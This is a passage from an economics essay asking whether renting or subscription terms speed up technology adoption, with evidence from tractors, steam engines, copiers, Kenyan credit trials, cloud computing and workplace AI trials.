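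By 1930 factory electrification was more complete in Japan than in the United States. Many small Japanese workshops had never had steam power, so they had no engines or shafting to scrap, and they first mechanised with small electric motors. This supports the idea that existing equipment held American factories back. But Japan also benefited from adopting a technology that others had already developed, as did Britain, which built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933 and had roughly caught up with America by the end of the decade.

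Knowledge can also tie an owner to an old plant. In their 2007 model of this period, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe assume that a new technology needs a new plant and that each plant has to learn how to use it. Suppose an old plant produces 100 a year, and a new one produces 80 in its first year and improves by 10% a year. The new plant overtakes the old one in its fourth year, but its total output since opening doesn't catch up until the sixth. Renting the motors would not shorten this delay. If the old plant produced only 85 a year, the new plant's total would catch up in the third year. Atkeson and Kehoe find that such a slow transition recurs only where people have built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology. An office whose clerks have spent twenty years learning its exceptions has more of this knowledge to lose by switching than a new firm does.

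Factory owners did rent power during these decades. Manufacturers bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity from utilities in 1909 and for 57% in 1919. Multiplying these figures by electric motors' share of factory drive capacity shows that purchased electricity ran about 9% of that capacity in 1909 and 30% in 1919. This growth accounts for about three quarters of the increase in electric drive over the decade. A factory owner who bought power by the unit no longer had to pay for a boiler, an engine and a generator.

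From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free. Devine reports that utilities had less success with firms that already generated their own power, since few owners would write off working equipment early. They did better with new plants and with small firms that could not afford a power station, some of which had previously rented a share of a turning shaft along with their floor space. In some places, these customers were the main source of growth. This pattern matches what theory predicts for renting, but it is harder to say how much of it the payment terms caused, because utility prices also fell substantially in real terms around 1914 to 1917.

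### Tractors

The farm tractor is a good test of whether capital was the bottleneck, because a tractor was expensive and took about half a century to replace the horse. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, give two measures of its progress in the United States:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 40% |
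| 1940 | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 97% |

Tractors supplied most of the pulling power on American farms when fewer than a quarter of farms had one, because large farms bought first and each tractor could do the work of several horses. For a machine that people buy outright, counting adopters can therefore make the change look slower than it was. With AI, the usual worry is that counting adopters makes the change look faster than it is.

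Olmstead and Rhode estimate how farm size and tractor use affected each other across the states from 1920 to 1959. A farm area with 10% more cropland per farm had about 8% higher odds of tractor ownership. Buying a tractor also led farmers to take on land. In a 1916 Illinois survey, about a third of the owners who found their tractors profitable had added land, an average of 120 acres. But larger farms explain only about 8% of the rise in tractor ownership between 1920 and 1960, and cheaper tractors and fuel relative to wages explain another 22%. Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the rest to a general effect of time, which includes better tractors and better-informed farmers.

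From the start, farmers could get a field ploughed by tractor with almost no capital by hiring a tractor owner. In 1905–1909, this custom work made up about 44% of the ploughing done by gasoline tractors in the western United States and Canada. Studies from 1915 to 1922 found that 40% or more of tractors did some custom work, and that owners with small farms were the most likely to offer it. By 1940 about a quarter of farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, and Olmstead and Rhode think contractors explain the increase in such farms in many areas. For farmers who wanted to buy, tractor makers often sold on credit, and horse advocates complained that local banks accepted tractors as security but not horses.

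A hired tractor did little good if the farmer still had to keep horses. Early tractors could plough and drive belts, but they couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. International Harvester introduced the first tractor that could, the Farmall, in 1924, and general-purpose models like it rose from 38% of tractor sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940. Even in 1940, about four in five farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2018) mainly argues that tractors spread rapidly in the narrow uses that suited them, then stopped spreading until the design became more general.

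Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* models tractor adoption on the assumption that every farmer can rent any amount of tractor, horse, land or labour at the market price, with no indivisible machines and no credit problems. This is equivalent to giving every farmer a perfect subscription. With the actual course of prices, wages and interest rates as inputs, the model still produces slow adoption along an S-shaped curve close to the real one.

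In the model, farmers adopted tractors slowly because early tractors were poor and the large amount of labour that horses needed was cheap until the 1940s. The estimated quality of tractors more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Holding wages at their 1910 level leaves the model with about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s, and holding quality at its 1910 level instead leaves a much larger shortfall.

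Manuelli and Seshadri find that tractor adoption would have been slow even with perfect renting, so slow adoption is not by itself evidence of a capital bottleneck. Some farmers may still have lacked money for a tractor. They choose the model's parameters to match the ratio of tractors to farm output in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests the model, and another model that includes credit problems might fit as well. They also take the price and quality of tractors as given, so the model doesn't explain why the machines improved when they did.

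The two accounts disagree about how much horse prices mattered. Olmstead and Rhode find that a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half what it had been in 1915, and they argue that cheap horses and cheap feed kept the old technology competitive. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, holding horse prices at their 1910 level makes hardly any difference, because the labour cost of working a horse mattered far more than its price. Under either account, farmers already owned working horses, and a rental market for tractors did nothing to take those horses out of use. Both accounts treat capital as at most one obstacle. For Olmstead and Rhode, it mattered mainly because large farms could spread the cost of a machine and probably borrowed on better terms. Hiring machines reduced the first of these advantages.

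### Steam engines, computers and copiers

Machine makers have charged for use since the eighteenth century. Matthew Boulton and James Watt, whose steam engine burned far less coal than the older Newcomen type, charged customers a third of the value of the coal they saved. If a mine's old engine burned 900 tons a year and Watt's burned 300, the fee would be the price of 200 tons. At £1 a ton, the mine would pay £200 a year and keep £400. At a quarter of that price, it would pay £50 and keep £100. Customers therefore ran little risk of paying for savings they did not get.

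This was a licence fee, not a lease of the engine. The customer still paid for the metal parts, the engine house and the labour of putting it up, so most of the upfront cost remained. Measuring the saving also caused disputes, and the partners later charged fixed annual sums, usually based on an engine's horsepower.

By 1800, when Watt's patent expired, customers had installed around 500 of his engines, perhaps a fifth of all the steam engines built in Britain during the century. They spread fastest in Cornwall, where mines had to bring in coal by sea, and slowly on the coalfields, where fuel was almost free. The fee was also higher where the engine was more valuable. But a mine owner with cheap coal had little reason to buy the engine even without a fee, so the regional differences are better evidence of how coal prices affected adoption than of how the contract did.

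IBM rented out its punched-card machines and refused to sell them until 1956, when a settlement with the US government required it to offer them for sale as well. Its first mass-produced computer, the 650, was announced in 1953 and rented for a little over $3,000 a month. IBM built nearly 2,000 of them. The 1401, announced in 1959, started at about $2,500 a month, and more than 10,000 went into use. IBM trained customers and maintained the machines, and both computers could read customers' existing punched cards. The 1401 was partly a retrofit because firms could keep their records and many of their routines.

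IBM's customers valued the lease, because many kept renting after 1956 when they could have bought. But the lease only weakly explains the growth. IBM had leased tabulating machines on much the same terms for decades, and the 650 and the 1401 sold in very different numbers under similar contracts. The 1401 was a better machine for the money and entered a larger market.

The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper office copier, is the case closest to a modern software subscription. A small company then called Haloid Xerox began supplying it to customers in 1960. Customers paid $95 a month for the machine and 2,000 copies, plus about 4 cents for each additional copy. The company serviced the machine, and customers could cancel at short notice. Users soon averaged about 2,000 copies a day. At 20 working days a month, that is 40,000 copies and a bill of about $1,615, including $1,520 for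 additional copies. The company's revenue rose from about $30 million in 1959 to more than $2 billion in 1972, though this includes later models and other products.

Despite the argument of the previous section, the charge per copy did little to hold down use, because few copies were worth less than 4 cents to the people making them. The copier also needed almost no complementary investment. An office worker could put a letter on the glass and press a button without retraining or a change in the filing system. That makes the 914 a favourable case, and may explain why the low monthly fee led so quickly to heavy use.

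The lease probably helped the Xerox 914 spread. An office in 1960 could not have known that it would want 20 times as many copies as the lease included, so a large outright purchase would have looked reckless, and a $95 trial let the office find out. But the 914 also copied onto ordinary paper while its main rivals needed special paper, and patents kept close imitators away for years. No comparable group of offices was offered the 914 for cash only, so there is no way to tell how many of the copiers offices would have acquired without the lease.

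### Have adoption lags shortened?

Economists have compared many technologies to see whether diffusion has become faster in general. In this work, an adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, excluding the years it then takes to spread there. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 47 years. The version published in 2010 gives 45.

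Records of first arrival are often missing, so this kind of study infers the date from the shape of the curve. The use of a new technology grows fast just after it arrives and then flattens. In its simplest form, with trend growth and a scaling factor left out, the logarithm of use rises with the logarithm of the years since arrival:

log of use = constant + ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *t* is the current year, *τ* the year of invention and *D* the lag. If a technology invented in 1900 reached one country after 10 years, its use there in 1960 is growing by about 1/50, or 2%, a year. If it reached another country after 40 years, its use there in 1960 is growing by 1/20, or 5%, a year. The curvature therefore shows the lag, and the height of the curve shows how intensively the country uses the technology.

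*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), the newest study of this type, covers 31 technologies, including recent digital and renewable-energy ones, in 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, but it falls from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Part of this drop is unavoidable because a technology invented in 2005 cannot yet show a lag of more than about 20 years, so countries that will get it late are missing from the average or counted as early. Lags have probably shortened, since other work also finds newer technologies arriving sooner, but 15 years is likely too low.

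The shortening also began too early for software subscriptions to have caused it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of technologies developed since 1925 converged three times as fast as their use of older ones. They also find that the same countries tend to lead in one technology after another. This suggests that income, skills and institutions matter a good deal, whatever terms suppliers offer.

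Diffusion within a country or industry is measured separately, as the time adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of eventual adopters. Manuelli and Seshadri collect earlier estimates of this time. The average for one group of 21 innovations was 15 years, and most of a group of 265 took between 15 and 30. Steam locomotives took 54 years and diesel locomotives 25. Hybrid corn, which farmers bought by the season, took 4 to 12 years, depending on the state. Its faster adoption is about what one would expect if capital and replacement cycles account for many of the years heavy equipment takes to spread, though corn is only one crop and its profits were large.

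Developing economies have caught up less in how intensively they use technologies than in how soon they get them. Fink and colleagues estimate that they use the technologies they have adopted at 53% of the intensity of advanced economies. This gap widened for older technologies but shows signs of narrowing for those from after 2000. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, find that differences in when technologies arrived explain much of the divergence between countries' incomes in the nineteenth century, while differences in how intensively countries used them explain the divergence in the twentieth.

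## Experiments that removed the upfront cost

Unlike the history of the Xerox 914, an experiment has a comparison group. Researchers offer the same product on different terms to randomly assigned groups, so any difference in take-up beyond chance comes from the terms. In a natural experiment, an outside event changes the terms for only some people, and researchers have to argue that the two groups would otherwise have had similar outcomes.

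### Stoves and water tanks in Kenya

Many households in Nairobi's informal settlements cook on a traditional charcoal stove that costs $2 to $5 and lasts about a year. A better-insulated model, the Jikokoa, cost $40 in shops, and most of its buyers were better off. *Credit, Attention, and Externalities in the Adoption of Energy Efficient Technologies* (Berkouwer and Dean, 2022) found that it cut a household's charcoal spending by 39%, saving about $237 over two years. The cook uses the same fuel in the same way, so there is almost nothing to learn. Nearly all of the 1,018 people in the study had already heard of the stove.

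To find out what these households would pay, field officers asked each person yes-or-no questions about prices until they reached the most that person would accept. They then opened an envelope containing a random price. Anyone whose maximum was at least that high bought the stove at the envelope's price, and everyone else could not buy it. Nobody could gain by misstating their maximum, because understating it could make them miss a price they would have accepted, and overstating it could commit them to paying more than the stove was worth to them.

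People who had to pay that day were willing to pay $12 on average, even though they had been given a month's notice to save. Others, chosen at random, could pay over three months at 1.16% interest a month, and they were willing to pay about $25. At the shop price of $40, 0.6% of the first group and 6.9% of the second would have bought. At $30, the price of a smaller model released later, the shares were 6.9% and 34.2%. At the $40 price, the three-month loan would therefore have raised sales as much as a $10 discount.

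Most households still wouldn't pay the shop price, probably because the loan was so short. The stove saves about $10 a month, but repaying $40 over three months takes nearly $14 a month. Over six months, the payments would have been about $7 a month. On average, people offered the loan were willing to pay roughly what the stove would save them in those three months. This supports the idea that more people will adopt a product if they can pay for it out of their gains than if they are offered a short loan, though the researchers did not test a longer loan.

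Some households spent a month answering text messages about their charcoal spending and then worked out what they would save in each month of the coming year. They offered no more than the others, so inattention to the savings wasn't the obstacle. Inattention to the repayments, however, did explain part of the loan's effect. When the researchers also reminded people of the repayments, the loan's effect on their offers fell by about $4, or a third. A low monthly fee might likewise attract some subscribers who overlook the later payments, and they would be among the most likely to cancel.

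The lender also carried a risk. By the end of the three months, about 13% of credit buyers had paid less than a tenth of what they owed. Field officers took back six stoves and could not find the other defaulters.

Jack, Kremer and colleagues (2023), in *Credit Access, Selection, and Incentives in a Market for Asset-Collateralized Loans*, tested a larger purchase with a lender that was better placed to collect. A plastic tank that holds 5,000 litres of rainwater cost 24,000 shillings (about $320), a fifth of what a typical household in the area consumed in a year. A dairy cooperative in central Kenya offered about 1,800 farmers a loan for the full price, repayable over 24 months at 1% a month. The researchers varied at random only what the farmer had to put up as security:

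| Security for the loan | Farmers offered it | Share who took it |
|---|---|---|
| One-third cash deposit, guarantors for the rest (the usual terms) | 419 | 2.4% |
| 4% deposit, a guarantor for 21%, the tank for 75% | 425 | 23.5% |
| 25% deposit, the tank for 75% | 450 | 27.3% |
| 4% deposit, the tank for 96% | 510 | 44.3% |

Every row had the same price and interest rate. Take-up was 18 times as high on the easiest terms as on the usual terms, so about 95% of the farmers who wanted the loan at that interest rate would have gone without it under the usual terms. The easier terms cost the cooperative little. It repossessed one tank out of 224 loans on the easiest terms, and two out of 205 when the researchers repeated the offer to other farmers two years later, at a higher price and interest rate. The cooperative then kept lending against the tank with a 20% deposit, and thirteen other cooperatives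 chose similar schemes, according to ATAI's *Encouraging Adoption of Rainwater Harvesting Tanks Through Collateralized Loans in Kenya*.

The tank loan protected the lender much as a rental would, because the lender could take the tank back. But the cooperative also bought the farmers' milk and deducted the repayments from what it owed them, and a tank of that size beside a house is hard to hide. A lender without those advantages might have lost as much as the stove lender did. A software supplier is in a stronger position than either lender because it can cut off a customer who stops paying.

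More than half of the farmers declined even the easiest loan. Some already had a tank, and borrowers also had to pay for gutters and a base, which added about 15% to the price. Lack of cash was the main obstacle for the farmers who changed their minds, but we can't tell from the trial how many of the others would have wanted a tank on any terms.

### New firms and rented servers

When Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, web start-ups no longer had to buy servers before they had customers, but companies developing new drugs gained little. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) used this difference as a natural experiment. They sorted industries by how often companies described themselves with words such as "online" and "web". They then compared first rounds of venture capital (money investors put into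 young companies in return for shares) before and after Amazon's launch, for 8,961 American start-ups funded between 2002 and 2010.

In the industries that could use Amazon's servers, the average first funding round fell by about 20% relative to other industries. But start-ups in those industries that survived three years or more raised as much in total as earlier ones had. Renting postponed spending on equipment until founders and investors knew whether the business worked. The file-storage company Dropbox, founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's servers until 2015 and then moved them to its own, which were cheaper at that scale.

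The number of start-ups receiving a first investment each year rose from about 375 to more than 700 in the affected industries, and from about 350 to 450 in the others. An example adapted from the study shows why a modest saving can have such a large effect. Suppose it costs $4 million to find out whether an idea works, and a company that passes this test is worth $30 million to its investors. The investors break even if the chance of passing is 13%. If the test costs $2 million, they break even at 7%, so they can back many ideas that were previously too unlikely to succeed.

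The extra money went disproportionately to younger and less experienced founders, and more of the companies failed after the first round. But those that raised a second round had gained nearly 20% more in value since the first round than similar companies in other industries. Ewens and colleagues take this to mean that investors were backing riskier ideas, not just worse ones. The investors also took fewer board seats, so the founders who probably needed advice most got less of it.

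The study measures funding, not how much each start-up used the cloud. The iPhone and the financial crisis arrived in the same years, but Ewens and colleagues found the same results after leaving out companies connected with iPhone apps, and they argue that the crisis affected venture capital mainly in 2009. Two of the three researchers advise and invest in Correlation Ventures, a fund that supplied some of the data. The 20% fall is far smaller than investors suggested. Marc Andreessen, for example, said that start-ups were paying 100 to 1,000 times less for each unit of computing than in the 1990s. Start-ups still had to pay their staff, which may explain much of the gap. Ewens and colleagues add that they classed whole industries as affected, including companies that gained nothing from the cloud, which makes the measured effect smaller.

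Two studies look at what happened inside firms that rented computing. In *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis followed British firms and used the arrival of fast fibre broadband as a natural experiment. Firms need a fast, stable connection to make much use of the cloud, and fibre reached different places at different times and speeds. Directly comparing cloud users with non-users could be misleading, because growing firms may be the ones that choose the cloud. Comparing firms by the broadband available to them avoids this problem.

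Cloud adoption raised the revenue, employment and productivity of firms under five years old, according to VoxEU's *Cloud computing and firm growth*. It didn't make older firms grow. Their productivity gains were weaker, and they reorganised by closing some of their sites. According to ITIF (2019), an American technology think tank, an early version of the study covering 2008 to 2015 found that employment at young firms that adopted the cloud grew 13% a year more than at similar firms that did not yet have the necessary broadband.

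This method attributes all of fibre's effects on a firm to the cloud. Faster broadband also makes it easier to sell online or work with distant customers, so some of the growth may have come from the connection itself. The cloud also lets staff at several sites use the same files and programs at once, which is a separate benefit from changing how a firm pays. But if better connections or shared files explained most of the gains, older firms should have grown too, unless young firms made better use of them. The pattern fits the prediction that renting helps most when a firm has little money and owns no equipment yet.

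*Economies before scale*, by Jin and McElheran, tracked U.S. manufacturing plants in Census Bureau data from 2006 to 2014. Young plants that rented information technology as needed were more likely to survive and grew faster, while those that invested in their own were more likely to fail. This is weaker evidence than the British comparison, because the abstract reports an association and the managers who chose to rent may have been more cautious in other ways. The advantage may not last. According to the published version (Jin and McElheran, 2025), renting gives young businesses access to the latest technology in the short term, while owning it helps them build their own abilities over time.

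ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was similar to the cloud in that new businesses could start using it without buying equipment. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) compares small areas of China that had more AI expertise before the release with areas that had less. It attributes about 410,000 extra new firms over the next two years to the release, or 6% of all new firms in the period. All of the increase came from small firms, and the number of new large firms fell. ChatGPT may have replaced staff whom a small founder could not afford. But it was new as well as cheap, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the price, and areas with more AI expertise may have been growing for other reasons.

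### Office workers given a paid licence

Large companies can pay for software, so the upfront cost should matter less to them, and their employees pay nothing when the company buys the licence. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used this arrangement in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* to study how much people use an AI tool that is free to them and runs inside programs they already have.

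Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 employees for an experiment. The researchers gave about half of them, chosen at random, a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. It can summarise an email chain, draft a reply or list the decisions made in a meeting. The others carried on as before. Microsoft's software recorded everyone's activity for at least six months, but not the content of their work.

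Ninety-one percent of workers with a licence used it at least once. The average worker used it in 41% of weeks, counting any week with at least one use. Only 1.6% used it every week. Weekly use peaked at 55% of workers when the licences arrived and settled at about 37% in the last two months.

Use of the assistant varied more by employer than by anything else the researchers could measure. The average worker used it in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and in 75% at another. Employer explained 26% of the variation between workers, while their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12%, and industry less than 5%. Some firms may have trained their staff or changed how they managed them, but the researchers had no data on this. All 66 firms had volunteered to be early users, so the gap between the keenest and least keen firms is probably wider across the whole economy.

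Time spent on email changed most. Workers had been spending 11.7 hours a week on it, and a licence cut this by 1.3 hours, about 3% of a 40-hour week. Dillon and colleagues also estimate that regular users, meaning those who used the assistant in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week. They divide the average saving by the extra share of people whom the licence turned into regular users, about 36%. This assumes that occasional users saved nothing, so the true figure for regular users is probably somewhat lower.

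Workers were most likely to use the assistant in meetings, but the time they spent in meetings didn't change. They didn't write more documents either, although they finished those they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anyone, while shorter or fewer meetings require a team to agree. The companion study, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), covers over 6,000 workers at 56 firms. Time in meetings fell significantly at some of those firms and rose significantly at just as many, so the unchanged average includes firms that moved in opposite directions.

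The trial can't show how much coordination would matter, because each firm could buy at most 300 licences and typically only about one in eight of a worker's close colleagues had one. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference between workers with more and fewer licensed colleagues, but even in the better-supplied half, an average of 37% of close colleagues had licences. Workers might have changed their meetings if their whole department had licences.

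Microsoft also employed several of the researchers and sold the product, though random assignment makes it hard to bias the comparison between the two groups. The study's age is a bigger limitation, because it covered the first year of an early tool that workers had little experience with. Use today should be higher. But there is still a gap between having the tool and changing the work. *How Organizations Use AI* (August 2026), a study of firms' use of ChatGPT, concludes that adoption is "only the beginning of deployment".

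### When money is not the obstacle

The Kenyan trials and the Copilot trial had different results because their users faced different obstacles. The Kenyan buyers knew what a stove was for but did not have $40. A year later, 98% of those who had bought one still had it, and it was still reducing their spending on charcoal. The office workers got the assistant free but had to work out what it was useful for. The comparison is loose, since cooking is a single daily task and office work is hundreds of different ones, but it suggests that free access is most valuable when users already know how to use the product.

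Several recent trials changed what firms knew about AI without changing its price. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, used a large survey of German firms to tell some randomly chosen firms about studies that had found productivity gains from AI, and others how many firms in their industry used it. Both groups came to expect more from AI, though they were no less uncertain about it. A year later, the information had made adoption more likely in firms where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions, so cost was probably not the only thing stopping them. Where the respondent had little authority, the information may not have reached the person who decides.

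In a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms, most also greatly underestimated how many of their competitors used AI and robots (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025, *The Innovation Race*). This slows the learning that the theory of waiting relies on, because a firm can't learn from its competitors' experience with a technology if it doesn't know they are using it.

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports the most direct test of the effect of knowledge when access is equal. The trial gave half of 515 fast-growing start-ups examples of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Both halves received the same AI tools, usage credits and technical training, according to McAulay's blog post about the trial. The start-ups that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers,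 and their revenue was 1.9 times that of the others.

The largest gains in revenue went to the top tenth of the firms, so a few great successes may account for much of the average. Young companies can also reorganise much faster than established firms. Even so, the trial shows that start-ups with equal access to AI can benefit from it very differently, depending on whether they know where to apply it. The treated start-ups needed 39.5% less outside capital than the other group, although they hired no fewer people. If that holds more widely, AI could reduce the cost of growing a business as well as the cost of starting to use AI.

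An employer can also find uses for AI on its workers' behalf. On Alibaba's shopping platform, customer service staff answer several customers at once by chat. The company gave randomly selected staff an AI assistant that identifies the customer's problem and proposes a solution. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that staff with the assistant worked faster and received higher ratings. The assistant disrupted the work of some of the best performers, so managers still had to do more than introduce it. But staff didn't have to work out which part of the job to use it for, which may be why it helped with their main task and not only with email.

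None of these AI trials varied what a firm pays. The companies that tested Copilot were large enough to buy hundreds of licences, so we can't infer from their patchy use how a low monthly fee affects a three-person business with no spare cash. The British cloud study and the Chinese figures on new firms suggest that the fee could matter a good deal to such a business. A direct test would offer small firms the same AI service at different, randomly assigned prices, and help half the firms at each price find uses for it.

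## Statistics on cloud computing and subscription software

Cloud computing has one of the longest statistical records of any technology that businesses rent rather than buy. To use it, a firm needed only an internet connection and a way to pay. In 2014, 97% of EU firms with at least ten employees had an internet connection, but only 19% paid for any cloud service, according to *Cloud computing services used by one out of every five enterprises* (2014) by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat has repeated the survey since then, so we can calculate how fast cloud computing spread.

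### Fitting the curve

Eurostat counts a firm as a cloud user if it pays for software, storage or computing power delivered from a provider's servers. The service must be easy to scale up or down and available on demand after setup. A firm that uses only free online storage does not count.

| Share of EU firms paying for cloud services (%) | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
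| As first published, with the UK | 19 | 21 | 26 | | | | |
| Later figures, without the UK | 17.8 | 19 | | 36 | 42 | 45.3 | 52.7 |

The first row comes from Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018). The second comes from later Eurostat releases, as reported in Greek City Times' *Greece nearly last in cloud computing usage; Cyprus fairs much better* (2021) and EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025*. Leaving out the UK lowers the early figures because 42% of British firms used cloud computing in 2018, which was above the average.

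The logistic formula is easy to fit by hand if we rearrange it. With *P* as the share of users and *c* as the ceiling, ln(*P* / (*c* − *P*)) should rise by *b* every year. If every firm eventually uses the cloud, this quantity was −1.53 in 2014 and 0.11 in 2025:

*b* = (0.11 + 1.53) / 11 ≈ 0.149

The rise from 10% to 90% then takes just under 30 years, from about 2010 to 2039. Using the original 19% and stopping at 45% in 2023 gives a *b* of 0.14 and a rise of 32 years. Fitting a line to all six figures in the second row gives a *b* of 0.16 and a rise of 27 years.

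Cloud services needed no large purchase and ran on computers that firms already had, yet they spread about as slowly as diesel locomotives, which took 25 years. Renting may still have helped, since firms might have taken even longer to buy the equivalent servers and programs. But the slow spread is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim, that the user's capital cost is the main obstacle to adoption. A defender of that version could reply that firms had little reason to hurry to rent e-mail because their existing e-mail already worked, whereas AI agents can do work that no earlier software could.

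The figures don't follow the curve closely from year to year. The share rose by about one point between 2014 and 2016, by six points between 2020 and 2021, and by three points over the next two years. Some of the 2021 jump may come from changes to the questionnaire. Eurostat's 2018 release listed seven kinds of cloud service, while the 2025 figures cover ten, including security software. In Ireland, the share of firms paying for any cloud service rose from 51% to 59% between 2020 and 2021, according to the Irish statistics office, CSO. Over the same period, the share renting file storage fell from 44% to 40%, and the share renting database hosting fell from 30% to 23%. In 2021, 32% of Irish firms reported renting security software, and some of them could have been newly counted as cloud users that year even if they had paid for online antivirus software for years.

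### Ceiling, firm size and definition

The assumption that every firm will eventually pay for the cloud matters more than the choice of starting figure. These are the results for lower ceilings, with each curve passing through the 2014 and 2025 figures:

| Ceiling | *b* | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Implied rise, 2023 to 2025 | Implied share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.149 | 30 | 7.4 points | 70% |
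| 85% | 0.165 | 27 | 6.8 points | 67% |
| 75% | 0.184 | 24 | 6.2 points | 64% |
| 60% | 0.258 | 17 | 4.0 points | 58% |

The share actually rose by 7.4 points between 2023 and 2025, which fits the highest ceiling best and makes a ceiling of 60% very unlikely. Data from Finland, the EU's leading user, may show where the curve will flatten. Statistics Finland's *Cloud services were used by 81 per cent of enterprises in 2022* (2022) reports a rise of 30 points in eight years. If that curve continued towards 100%, the share would be about 90% in 2026, but Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports 85%. A ceiling of 85% to 95% therefore seems more likely than 100%, and the climb probably takes somewhat less than 30 years.

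Firm size and the type of service make a larger difference. Eurostat reports the use of each service as a percentage of cloud users, so the table below multiplies that percentage by the share of firms that pay for any cloud service. The ceiling is 100% throughout. The 2014 figures for individual sizes and services still include the UK.

| Who counts as a user | 2014 | 2025 | *b* | Years from 10% to 90% | Year the curve reaches 50% |
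|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cloud service, 10 or more employees | 18% | 53% | 0.15 | 30 | 2024 |
| Any cloud service, 250 or more employees | 35% | 85% | 0.21 | 21 | 2017 |
| Any cloud service, 10 to 49 employees | 17% | 49% | 0.14 | 31 | 2025 |
| Rented e-mail | 13% | 45% | 0.16 | 28 | 2026 |
| Rented accounting or finance software | 6% | 31% | 0.18 | 25 | 2030 |
| Rented computing power for the firm's own programs | 3% | 15% | 0.15 | 29 | 2037 |

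The 2025 figures by firm size come from *Half of the Businesses in Cyprus Use Cloud Computing* (Thiopoulou, 2026). All three services spread at about the same speed, but accounting software is about three years behind e-mail and computing power is a decade behind. The last row is the least reliable because a firm that rents finished programs may never need to rent bare computing power.

Eurostat's headline figures also leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are most firms in any country. A few countries survey them, and DBnomics' *Cloud computing services by size class of enterprise* (2025) collects the results. In Spain, 5% of these firms paid for cloud services in 2017 and 12% in 2025. At that rate, the climb would take about 36 years. In Sweden, the share went from 28% to 32% over the same period, after peaking at 34%. The logistic formula gives a climb of well over a century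 for Sweden, so the ceiling for its smallest firms is probably much lower than 100%. Many of them are one-person businesses that may need only a free e-mail account.

Reported cloud use was higher in the US than in the EU. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020) uses the US Census Bureau's 2018 business survey, which covered about 850,000 firms. NCSES, the federal statistics centre that worked on the survey with the bureau, reports that 41% of firms with one to four employees used the cloud in 2017, as did 52% of firms with 10 to 19 employees and 63% of those with 100 to 249. In 2018, only 23% of EU firms with 10 to 49 employees did.

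American firms may well have started earlier, but the questions in the two surveys also differ. A later round of the US survey had a separate question for each computing function and gave Dropbox, OneDrive and Google Drive as examples of one, according to a table from NCSES. A small firm is more likely to recognise a brand it uses than to know that it meets a definition of cloud computing. Commercial surveys can differ from official ones even more. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Enterprises buying cloud services and individuals using internet storage* (2016) cites the market research company IDC, which found that half of all companies worldwide used at least one SaaS product in 2014. That is well over twice Eurostat's figure for the use of any cloud service.

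### Large firms went first

In Europe, large firms took up the cloud sooner and faster than small firms, although economic theory predicted that renting would help small firms most. The share of large firms paying for cloud services was 18 percentage points above that of small firms in 2014 and 35 points above it in 2025.

Part of the gap comes from counting a whole firm as a user if anyone in it rents a program, since a company with 500 employees has many more departments where somebody might do so. Switching also costs small firms more per employee. Renting removes the price of the server, but choosing a service, moving the data and reading the contract still take about as long for 15 people as for 500. If that work costs 3,000 euros and the service saves 100 euros a year per employee, a firm of 15 recovers the cost in two years and a firm of 500 in about three weeks.

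In a later US Census survey of more than 300,000 firms, adoption of five advanced technologies, including the cloud, was concentrated among young firms as well as large ones (Anderson, Beede and colleagues, 2022). Young firms have no old systems to move to the cloud. In the British study of fibre broadband, the cloud also made young firms grow but not older ones.

If every new firm had paid for cloud services from its first day, no old firm had switched, and 5% of firms had been replaced each year, the share of firms using the cloud would have risen from 18% in 2014 to 53% in 2025, almost exactly as it did. But large companies are rarely new, and half of them started paying for cloud services over those years, so many old firms did switch. Eurostat's figures don't show how much of the growth came from new firms and how much from old firms switching. Still, the average rise of 3 points a year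 was slow enough that ordinary turnover of firms could have produced it.

### How much firms rent

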